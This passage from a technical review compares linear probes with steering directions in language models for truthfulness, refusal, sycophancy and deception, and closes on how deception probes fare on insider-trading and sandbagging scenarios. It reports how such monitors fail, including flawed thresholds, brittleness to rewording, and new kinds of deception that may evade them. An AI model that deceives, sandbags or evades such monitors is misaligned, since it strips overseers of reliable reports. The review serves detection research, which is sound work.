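noise variance along mean difference / noise variance along probe = (d-prime of probe / (cosine × d-prime of mean difference))²

The cosines at λ = 1 are between 0.25 and 0.46. The noise variance along the mean difference is more than nine times that along the probe, even with the values that make this ratio smallest. Yet for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the mean difference steers four to five times as strongly as the probe at the same side effect.

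The explanation may be geometric. Sadeghi and Becker assume that the output responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference, which is the pattern that the concept leaves in the activations. The probe's small cosine with the mean difference would then reduce the effect to between a quarter and a half, and the side-effect limit allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong to make up for it. This predicts a truthfulness effect of 0.33 to 0.38 at λ = 1, against measured values of 0.21 in Llama, 0.25 in Qwen and 0.64 in Gemma. Over the whole family, the predicted and measured curves correlate at 0.91 to 1.00. On this account, the best probe steers badly because it points well away from the mean difference, not because low noise itself makes a direction useless for steering.

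The result also holds at other depths. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using fewer values of λ. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception is truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference has almost no steering effect and both abilities peak at λ = 1. In 55 of the 59 combinations, the two ranges of best directions don't overlap at all, although their criterion allows overlap. The 59 results aren't independent, since they come from three models and two datasets.

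The gap between how well probes detect a concept and how well steering changes it also depends on depth. At layer 10 of Llama, the best truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.946, and steering along the mean difference multiplies the odds of the true answer against its closest rival by about 1.6. At layer 28, the AUROC is still 0.937, but the same steering changes those odds by only about 1%. Sentiment doesn't follow this pattern, as its steering effect in Llama is largest at layer 28.

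### Where exactly steering peaks

The exact direction that steers best is much less stable than its position relative to the best probe. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steers 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference in the main runs. When Sadeghi and Becker apply the probe to the same texts that they steer, this advantage disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, an intermediate direction appears to steer 87% better when the texts match, but most of this apparent gain arises because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect in that run.

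The best direction for steering also depends on the method. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated the activation toward a direction instead of adding the direction, the peak moved to λ between 3 and 32. This peak was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in the four cases where rotation could produce the required side effect. With rotation, an intermediate direction steered truthfulness in Llama 1.7 times as strongly as the mean difference did. Part of that advantage is an artifact, because for intermediate directions, but not for the mean difference, their rotation acts more strongly on the test questions than on the neutral sentences.

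A steering peak at λ = 100 is still very far from a preference for low-noise directions. At that value, the correction halves the weight of an axis whose noise is 100 times the average and barely affects axes with ordinary noise. At most 40 of 4,096 axes can be that noisy. The best steering direction is therefore nearly the same as the mean difference, with less weight on a few of the noisiest axes. Reducing their weight could help if pushing along those axes uses up the permitted side effect without changing the concept. This would explain why the linear prediction for Qwen's truthfulness effect at λ = 100 is 1.11, slightly above the effect of the mean difference and close to the measured 1.12.

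Sadeghi and Becker also steered models toward "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions, where the two roles are harder to tell apart. On questions where a model gave varying wrong answers, the mean difference raised the share of abstentions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the probe was clearly weaker only in Llama. Cross-validation had chosen a λ of 3 to 32 for these probes, which overlaps with the range where steering works well for sentiment. Most of the positive examples were questions on which the model abstained anyway, so the direction may represent an intention to abstain more than a lack of knowledge.

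Probes for truthfulness and sentiment transfer between models more reliably than steering directions do. After a linear translation fitted on neutral text, a probe keeps 65% to 79% of the d-prime of the target model's own probe. A translated mean-difference steering direction keeps 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 9 of 12 cases, it keeps a smaller share than the probe does. Some of the loss may come from the translation, which fits the concept texts worse than neutral text.

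### Birth years and a hidden process

Emneby and colleagues ran their swap experiments on the birth years of named people. Birth year has no bearing on safety, but the experiments are useful because the correct result of each swap is known. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and took the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8. They then swapped scores between pairs of people and compared the decade the model predicted with the decade in which the second person was born.

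They compared an unregularized probe, a ridge probe whose penalty they chose for its performance in swaps, and a direction trained by gradient descent on the swap results. This last method, distributed alignment search, does not train the direction to predict birth year.

| Direction | Total variance | Error in reading birth year | Squared error in decades after swap | Angle to intervention-trained direction |
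|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.021 | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 3.83 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Intervention-trained | 8.28 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Swapping along the unregularized probe's direction leaves the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The direction that works best in swaps is the worst of the three for reading birth year, with an error of 0.69 on a scale where always guessing the average year would score 1. Even swapping along this direction gives only partial control, reducing the typical error from 3.7 decades to about 2.5.

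In this experiment, a test on new names would have shown that the unregularized probe generalizes poorly. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.28. Their other experiment shows that a probe can pass this kind of test and still fail at steering. They used a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states, a task that requires tracking the probability of each state. On held-out sequences, the unregularized probe estimated these probabilities with less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error. But pushing the activation along its directions hardly changed the predictions, and left an error about a hundred times as large as the ridge probe's. The variance along the unregularized probe's directions was about 10⁻⁸, compared with 5 for the ridge probe's and 10 for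 the intervention-trained directions.

The swap experiment shows that natural differences along the unregularized birth-year probe don't affect the predicted decade. It is a weaker test of how the model would respond to a larger change in that direction, so it doesn't establish that models use high-variance directions and ignore low-variance ones. The effect of a swap depends on the natural spread of the scores, which is about 13 times smaller along the unregularized probe than along the ridge probe. For swaps to have equal effects, the output would have to be 13 times as sensitive to each unit of movement along the unregularized probe. Emneby and colleagues also searched among combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights in that probe, and found no direction along which swaps worked.

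The other problem is the common 1/d baseline, which is the average variance per dimension. The highest-variance component has a variance of 25,570, which by itself raises the average over all 4,096 dimensions to at least 6.2. That variance is about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, and the ridge probe gives the component little weight. The ridge direction's variance of 3.83 is therefore below average, and the intervention-trained direction's variance is at most 1.3 times the average. Both directions have far more variance than the unregularized probe, but neither has high variance by this baseline. All of these figures are total variances.

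### Refusal

In the best-known steering result for a safety concept, Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction mediates refusal in the open chat models they studied. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them refuse harmful ones less often. Because the direction is a mean difference, the result shows that the models' behavior depends on a direction at the steering end of the regularized family, but not how well a lower-noise direction would have worked.

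Later work has split refusal into several parts. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before fine-tuning to those after it, then broke the change into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much fine-tuning altered the activations along each one. In later layers, the top-ranked direction predicts refusal about as accurately as an ordinary refusal probe. Some lower-ranked directions respond to fictional or hypothetical framing, or to role-playing.

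These smaller directions also influence the dominant one. In one example, Pan and colleagues traced the dominant direction at layer 25 back through the network. The dominant directions at layers 14 and 15 had relevance scores of 0.52 and 0.58, while the smaller directions they examined had scores of about 0.1 in magnitude, some of them negative. Their intervention experiments suggest that the smaller directions regulate different parts of what the model learned in safety training. Refusal may therefore be close to a single direction in late layers but depend on several signals in earlier ones.

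This ranking measures how much fine-tuning changed each direction, so a direction can come first even if the activations vary little along it. Pan and colleagues also extracted components directly from the fine-tuned model's activations, and none of the ones they tried predicted refusal. Refusal therefore doesn't appear to coincide with any single high-variance component, though it could be spread over several of them and still be noisier than average.

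Measuring noise along harm directions can't fill this gap, because harmfulness and refusal are partly separate signals, as their nearly perpendicular directions in GPT-OSS suggest. Pan and colleagues' results are consistent with this separation. In early layers, an ordinary refusal probe outperforms their dominant direction, and they suggest that the probe picks up early signs of harmfulness. Pushing a model along a refusal direction until it refuses therefore doesn't necessarily make it represent the request as harmful, and an accurate harm probe may not point along a direction that controls refusal.

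Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, compared linear probes with mean differences for six safety-related behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B. They define the success rate as the increase in the share of outputs that show the desired behavior.

| Behavior | Linear probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 32% | 34% |
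| Sycophancy | 16% | 16% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 14% | 14% |
| Survival instinct | 10% | 14% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 24% | 38% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 8% | 2% |

With 50 prompts per behavior, the difference between two rates of about 30% has a standard error of roughly nine percentage points, so even the 14-point difference for coordination could be chance. The comparison rules out a very large advantage for the mean difference in steering refusal, but it couldn't have detected a moderate one. The success rate also doesn't measure side effects.

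Zhao and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant features from the directions. They passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, kept the entries that differed most between the classes, and recomputed the mean difference. The best of four settings improved steering for five of the six behaviors, for example from 16% to 26% for sycophancy. Steering for refusal got slightly worse at every setting. Picking the best of four settings on 50 prompts makes gains look larger than they are, so this is at most a hint that removing irrelevant features from the mean difference improves steering.

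### When steering vectors fail

For many behaviors, steering along the mean difference is unreliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviors in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each behavior, they used multiple-choice questions with one answer that matched the behavior and one that didn't. They averaged the differences between the two answers' activations over 250 questions, added the result to the activations on 500 new questions, and measured how the model's preference between the answers changed. On average, the preference shifted toward the matching answer, but for about a third of the questions it shifted away. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behavior to 50% for the least reliable.

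Two measurements on the training data predict which behaviors will steer well. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. The second is d-prime along the mean difference. Higher values of both correlate with larger steering effects and with fewer questions that move the wrong way. The two classes form tight, separate clusters along the steering direction for behaviors that steer well, but overlap for those that steer badly.

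Only d-prime measures noise along the steering direction. Directional agreement depends on how the examples are paired and on the spread of their differences over all dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the work, gives numbers from which we can estimate directional agreement. An individual difference is about twice as long as the mean difference for the most steerable behaviors, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the individual differences have similar lengths, their average cosine with the mean difference is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

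The correlation between d-prime and effect size comes partly from the method. Braun and colleagues add the mean difference at its original length, so a behavior with a narrow gap between its means gets a shorter steering vector as well as a lower d-prime. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, because the sign of the effect shouldn't depend on length when the steering vector is small. That share also falls as d-prime rises, so length alone doesn't explain the relationship. The plots rescale every behavior to the same gap, so they don't show whether a low d-prime comes from unusual noise or just from a narrow gap.

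High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering either. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behavior made the differences from individual prompt pairs agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. A likely reason is that every pair then contains the same two instructions, which add the same constant to every difference, whether or not that constant is related to the behavior. Vectors for the same behavior from different prompt types had cosines as low as 0.07 but performed similarly across datasets, so evidently more than one direction can steer a given behavior about equally well.

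Braun also measured separation along the Fisher discriminant and the weights of a logistic regression. Along these directions, even the classes of a poorly steerable behavior hardly overlap. This is expected, because he measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the directions, and some direction can almost always separate so few points in the model's 4,096 dimensions. Across the 36 behaviors, d-prime along the Fisher discriminant had no significant correlation with d-prime along the mean difference. To predict whether steering will work, researchers should measure noise along the steering direction.

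### Pushing along quiet directions to protect fluency

Steering often damages a model's writing. If grammar depends on high-variance directions, steering only along low-variance ones should do less harm. Acharya and colleagues tested this by splitting each of their word-level concept vectors according to the axes of the output vocabulary. One part lay along the 10% of axes with the highest variance, and another along the 10% with the lowest. They added each part at four layers in the second half of the model and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages (higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text).

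| Model and strength | Increase in perplexity, high-variance part | Increase in perplexity, low-variance part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 20 | 82% | 197,000% |
| Mistral-7B, 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

The low-variance part did less damage in the Gemma model and both Llama models. In Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B it did as much or more, and at the higher strength it destroyed Qwen's ability to predict text. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to report after seeing the full range of results. Several of these strengths disrupt the model so badly that the comparison has little practical meaning.

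The successes are less surprising than the failures. The variance here is measured over the output vocabulary, not over activations, so a push along a high-variance axis should change the next token more, unless later layers transform it first. Perplexity measures only damage to ordinary text, so a part that has no effect could score well.

### What steering says about low-variance directions

For truthfulness, the best direction for probing differs from the best direction for steering. A noise-corrected probe does so well on TruthfulQA because part of the difference between true and false answers lies in low-noise directions. But steering along the much noisier mean difference generally changes the output more. Sentiment shows the same ordering, though the disadvantage of steering along the probe direction is smaller and less stable. Both conclusions concern noise relative to other directions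 in the same family, so neither establishes that the best probe direction is less noisy than a random one.

The birth-year results suggest that neither low nor high variance reliably indicates which direction the model uses. The unregularized probe's direction had so little variance that natural differences along it had no effect, but the highest-variance component wasn't the one the model used for birth year either. This is consistent with the truthfulness sweep, where steering works best along a direction that keeps most of the mean difference but scales down the highest-variance axes. In both cases, good steering is compatible with a moderate correction for noise but not an extreme one.

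Among the safety concepts, refusal has the strongest evidence of causal use, but only for mean differences and for directions that safety training changed. None of these experiments measures the within-class variance along a refusal direction, so they don't show whether it is low-noise. Probes and mean differences steer sycophancy and corrigibility about equally well, though the sample is too small to separate them, and those experiments don't show whether the directions are low-noise either, because they don't measure within-class variance. The noise estimates suggest that the harmfulness direction is much noisier than a random one, but the refusal experiments don't test whether it affects model behavior.

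No one has run a comparable test for deception. Bajwa and Poesio steered along a mean difference for deception, but we would need a sweep at a fixed side effect to find out whether the directions that detect deception best also affect it. Without one, a deception probe's accuracy is evidence only that the activations contain a sign of deception. That is enough for a monitor as long as the sign still accompanies deception when the data change.

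## How truth directions hold up on new kinds of statements

The first well-known failure of truth probes was on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using activations from LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. The training statements covered topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and few contained a negation. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on statements about science, a topic left out of training, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53% and 60%.

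These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later work explains them. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, replaced the single truth direction with two, the general truth direction and the polarity direction described earlier. Suppose that true and false statements are G apart along the general direction and P apart along the polarity direction, and that the two directions are perpendicular. The mean difference is then (G, P) for affirmative statements and (G, −P) for negated ones. A probe along the first of these finds a gap of

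(G² − P²) / √(G² + P²)

between true and false negated statements. If P is larger than G, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

### Three causes of failure

A probe's d-prime can be low on new statements for three reasons. The difference between the class means may have shrunk, that difference may have become less aligned with the probe, or the noise along the probe may have grown.

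Two observations help to tell these apart. The first is an AUROC well below 0.5, which means that the mean difference has turned, because with roughly normal scores a smaller gap or more noise can only push AUROC down to 0.5. The second is how well a fresh probe does when trained on the new statements. If it also does badly, the gap is small relative to the noise in every direction the probe could find, and researchers can't tell from AUROC alone whether the gap shrank or the noise grew. If it does well, the classes are still separable, and the old probe fails because the mean difference turned or because it relies on axes that have become noisy.

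### Negation across layers and models

Negation is a clear case of the truth direction turning. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from layer 4 onwards these were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10. The probes still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but they scored the false ones higher, so a smaller gap between the classes or more noise can't explain the failure. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe works on both affirmative and negated statements.

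The formula above fits this pattern. If the variance shares of the two directions are proportional to G² and P², the cosine between the affirmative and negated mean differences is about −0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and positive by layer 16.

Bao and colleagues argue that whether truth probes generalize to negated statements also depends on how capable the model is. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they probed each model at only one layer, roughly a third to two fifths of the way through. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, which is about where the polarity and general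 directions are equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Smaller models might have succeeded at a deeper layer.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained a nonlinear probe on negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that it could still separate true statements from false ones, with no loss of AUROC.

### Counting and arithmetic

Harder statements cause a different kind of failure. The table gives results from Poulis and colleagues, all at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Facts" are single, negated and joined statements about cities. In the rows marked "asked to judge", the prompt asks the model about the statement, for example whether it is correct, and ends with "Answer:".

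| Probe trained on | Tested on | Prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | Statement alone | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | The same task | Statement alone | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic, one operation | Facts | Statement alone | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic, one operation | Facts | Asked to judge | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic, two operations | Facts | Asked to judge | 0.96 |
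| Arithmetic, two operations | Arithmetic, three operations | Statement alone | Below 0.65 |
| Arithmetic, three operations | The same task | Asked to judge | 0.59 |

The two counting rows show two separate losses. A probe trained and tested on two-city statements is almost perfect, but one trained and tested on five-city statements reaches an AUROC of only 0.82. True and false statements are therefore harder to separate, and the earlier variance estimates suggest that this is mostly because the gap between them shrank. The two-city probe does much worse on five-city statements, with a d-prime of about 0.25 against 1.3 for the probe trained on them. A likely reason is that the truth direction turned, since the model can judge a two-city statement by checking two facts, without counting. AUROC drops as soon as the list has three cities and falls little further with four or five, which suggests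 that the difficulty is counting rather than sentence length.

Arithmetic probes transfer better to a different subject than to harder arithmetic. A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" ranks true statements about cities above false ones almost perfectly, yet a probe trained on two operations barely works on three. We would expect the reverse if the direction were specific to arithmetic. More plausibly, the model hasn't computed the harder result by the final token, so its representations of true and false statements differ too little for any probe to separate them well. Even a probe trained on three operations has a poor AUROC on them, which supports this explanation, but it had only 700 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, so sampling error may account for some of the loss. Poulis and colleagues found the same limit on counting tasks in all four models they tested, which had 2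 to 9 billion parameters.

### Asking the model to judge

Asking the model to judge a statement changes the direction a probe finds. For simple facts, directions fitted with and without the question are almost perpendicular, while directions fitted with differently worded questions are close to each other. Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to find out why. Replacing the final colon with a period made almost no difference. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer" gave a direction close to the one for the statement alone. Putting the meaningless words "Green table running bright" before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the direction, but less than the real question did. Transfer between tasks then stayed much as it was without a question.

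The question and the answer cue thus seem to work together, possibly because the final token then carries the verdict the model is about to give, which has the same form for cities and sums. That would explain why arithmetic probes transfer better to facts when the model is prompted for a judgment. It would also mean that the probe partly detects a planned answer, which would make it less useful for detecting deliberate lies. The benefit varies between models. In the two Gemma models, the clearest improvement was in transfer from counting to facts rather than from arithmetic to facts.

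Probes trained on plain statements often lose accuracy when the prompt adds the question. The loss is large at every layer for counting, but for single and negated facts it ranges from small to sharp depending on the layer. New probes trained on the simple facts with the question included still do well, which rules out a general loss of separability for those facts.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lies

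Even simple statements can be true in different ways. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

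They used about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types and 4,000 for the last. In most cases, they presented the statement as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." They fitted logistic regressions to activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the reply.

Every probe has an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of statement, and probes for all five types transfer well to the others. For example, a definitional probe reaches 0.99 on empirical statements. These figures are slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the fitting method based on how well probes transferred among these same types.

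The same probes almost entirely fail on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect such lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert who prefers a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. Some of these replies could be true, since the original answer could be wrong. But the result was nearly the same when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, where any changed answer is false.

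A second test separates truth from what the user expects. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction, and Ying and colleagues count it as the lie. Probes trained on the five ordinary types again score about 0.55 on these statements. A probe trained on the inverted labels scores about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, so the mean difference has changed direction. This result depends on the definition of a lie, and many people would not call a true statement a lie just because a role-play asked for a false one. Because the labels are reversed, a probe that detected only literal truth would also score below chance here.

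The cause of the drop is less certain for sycophancy. A newly trained probe reaches an AUROC above 0.95, so the classes remain separable. If only the noise had changed, its variance along the old probe's direction would have to rise more than 150-fold to lower AUROC from 0.95 to 0.55. It seems more likely that the truth direction rotated, but the probes were trained with very weak regularization in 8,192 dimensions, so they may rely on low-noise directions that became much noisier. The study doesn't report the within-class variance needed to distinguish these explanations.

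### Is there a general truth direction?

A single probe trained on all the datasets does well on each, including those with sycophantic and inverted lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes fail to transfer. They propose a spectrum of directions, some of which apply to all kinds of truth, some to a few and some to only one.

The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general feature than it seems. Suppose ten datasets each have their own mean difference. In 8,192 dimensions, some direction always gives all ten the same positive gap, as long as no mean difference is a linear combination of the others. The joint probe's accuracy also shows that the noise along such a direction is low enough for the probe to work, but it doesn't show that the model combines the ten. The probe was also trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested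 on. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

Their erasure experiment gives better evidence that the types differ. They removed all linear information about one type of truth from the activations and trained new probes on the other types. These probes were still almost perfect on their own type, and they transferred to some of the others but failed on the rest. If all types had shared one mean difference, erasing it for one type would have erased it for all. The mean differences need not be far apart, though, because a small remaining gap along a low-noise axis is enough for an accurate probe.

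Steering along the specific directions also worked better than steering along the general one, but only slightly. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the specific directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 1.05 on average, while the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93.

### How post-training changes the picture

Sycophancy is closer to other kinds of falsehood in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in the chat models made from them. Ying and colleagues compared the two types of model using probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth.

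These probes have an AUROC of 0.74 (d-prime 0.9) on sycophantic lies in the Llama base models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The AUROC falls to 0.62 (d-prime 0.4) in the larger chat model and 0.59 (d-prime 0.3) in the smaller one. The questions have the same format in both cases, so format alone can't explain the drop.

The directions also move apart, which supports the view that turning is the cause. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but so far they have shown only that the two changes occur together. In the Qwen models, the shift appears only with much stronger regularization, so it depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

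### Why correlated scores predict transfer

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, took the near-zero cosines between truth probes for different tasks as a sign that the tasks have separate truth directions. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure. For probes with weights a and b, they use what they call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

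cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the total covariance of the test data. The formula uses Σ itself, although the measure's name usually implies an inverse covariance. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

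Two probes can have almost perpendicular weights and still give nearly the same scores. Suppose both put a weight of 1 on an axis with variance 16, and each also puts a weight of 4 on its own separate axis with variance 0.01. The cosine between their weights is 0.06, but their scores have a correlation of 0.99. Probes with similar weights can also give nearly opposite scores. If both put a weight of 4 on the same low-variance axis but weights of 1 and −1 on the high-variance one, their cosine is 0.88 and their correlation is −0.98.

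Across pairs of datasets, the correlation between scores predicts the AUROC of a transferred probe with an R² of 0.98, while the ordinary cosine does so with an R² of 0.56. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was at least 0.95 for the correlation and at most 0.55 for the cosine. Most of this close linear relationship follows from the formulas introduced earlier, though Ying and colleagues leave explaining it to future work.

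Let b be the Fisher discriminant for the test data. Its pattern, Σb, is then proportional to the mean difference δ, so aᵀΣb is proportional to the gap along a. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

correlation of a's score with the label = cos_Σ(a, b) × correlation of b's score with the label

If b is nearly perfect, the second factor on the right is close to 1, and the Mahalanobis cosine almost equals the correlation r between the transferred probe's score and the label. With normal scores and classes of equal size, d-prime is 2r/√(1 − r²). AUROC is then 0.61 for r = 0.2, 0.73 for r = 0.4, 0.86 for r = 0.6 and 0.97 for r = 0.8. A straight line fits AUROC as a function of r with an R² above 0.99 for r from −1 to 1.

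This prediction is of little use in advance, because computing it requires a probe trained on the test domain, and anyone with the labels to train that probe could measure the AUROC directly. It also doesn't identify the cause of a failure, since either a narrow gap along the old probe or large noise along it can make the correlation low.

Ying and colleagues also describe truth as lying in lower-variance subspaces, because true and false statements mix along the top two principal components. But they estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so a direction could have far less variance than the top two components and still have much more than the average direction.

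### Logic and question answering

Probes trained on single facts also work, to varying degrees, on compound statements and answers to questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.5 for every topic when they joined two facts with "and" or "or", though the results for "or" were weaker on three topics. The probes also transferred to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Including wrong answers among the examples in the MMLU prompt made almost no difference.

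In one practical test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, a d-prime of about 1.1. That is enough separation to be useful for filtering answers, but far less than the near-perfect separation seen with simple facts.

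A change in the truth direction doesn't seem to be the main problem on MMLU, because probes trained on MMLU generally had a lower AUROC there than probes trained on simple facts. The comparison isn't decisive, because the MMLU probes were trained on only about 4,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, so sampling error could hide the advantage of a better direction.

Cleaner training data don't necessarily help a direction transfer. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* describes directions fitted to pairs of programs that differ only in a bug. On one benchmark, these directions separated such pairs very accurately but didn't transfer to choosing the correct program among several candidates. One possible reason is that candidate programs also differ in style and structure, which adds noise that the matched pairs lack. Another is that the direction for a small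 inserted bug may differ from the direction for the mistakes models make themselves. The accuracies don't show which explanation is right.

### Reworded and corrupted statements

Haller and colleagues changed the wording of statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and reordered their words in the style of Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, in ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so any drop in performance means that true and false statements became harder to separate, not that a probe trained on the original wording failed to transfer.

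On the simplest dataset, AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it more than the other changes did, although the translated text was no less predictable. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and shallowest in Gemma-3 4B, so greater size did not prevent it. The exact slopes deserve less weight because, for MMLU in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper reports −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another.

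Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is itself brittle. The best support for this is that when the models themselves were asked whether a statement was true or false, the probabilities they gave the two answers also became less accurate as the text grew stranger. The decline was no gentler on exam questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form.

We can't tell from these results whether the gap shrank or the noise grew, and the two may happen together. Suppose the classes start with a gap of 4 and a within-class standard deviation of 1, and typos make 30% of the statements unintelligible to the model, so that their scores fall midway between the classes. The average gap shrinks to 2.8, and the standard deviation rises to about 1.36 because each class now mixes both kinds of statement. d-prime falls from 4 to about 2.1, even though the scores of the other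 70% haven't changed. Such a mixture would be visible in a histogram of the scores but not in a single AUROC.

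## How deception and harm probes hold up on new data

A deception probe has to recognize lies unlike those in its training data, because nobody has a large collection of lies that models told without being instructed to. Researchers train probes on artificial examples and test them on more realistic scenarios, an approach that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) established in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a logistic regression on simple factual statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction, a design that Natarajan and colleagues later adopted. The test scenarios in the 2025 paper include insider trading, where a model acting as a trader can hide that it used inside information, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on some tasks. The probe's AUROC on such scenarios was above 0.96.

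The probe appeared to catch at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. A reply's score is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all replies. With the correct threshold, the detection rate on role-playing scenarios falls from 96% to 73%.

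The correction must have raised the threshold, which is surprising because averages usually vary less than single-token scores. This could happen if the highest-scoring ordinary replies are short and contribute few tokens to the pool. The lower detection rate, 73%, is also easier to reconcile with the AUROC. If scores are normally distributed, it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, while 96% would require 0.998.

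Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that the threshold is unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, can greatly change the share of lies the probe catches. The probe also flags some completely honest replies, and Natarajan and colleagues found that it often flags fiction. Part of the problem may be that researchers insert the training statements as if the model had written them, while the test replies are the model's own.

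### Choosing which components to use

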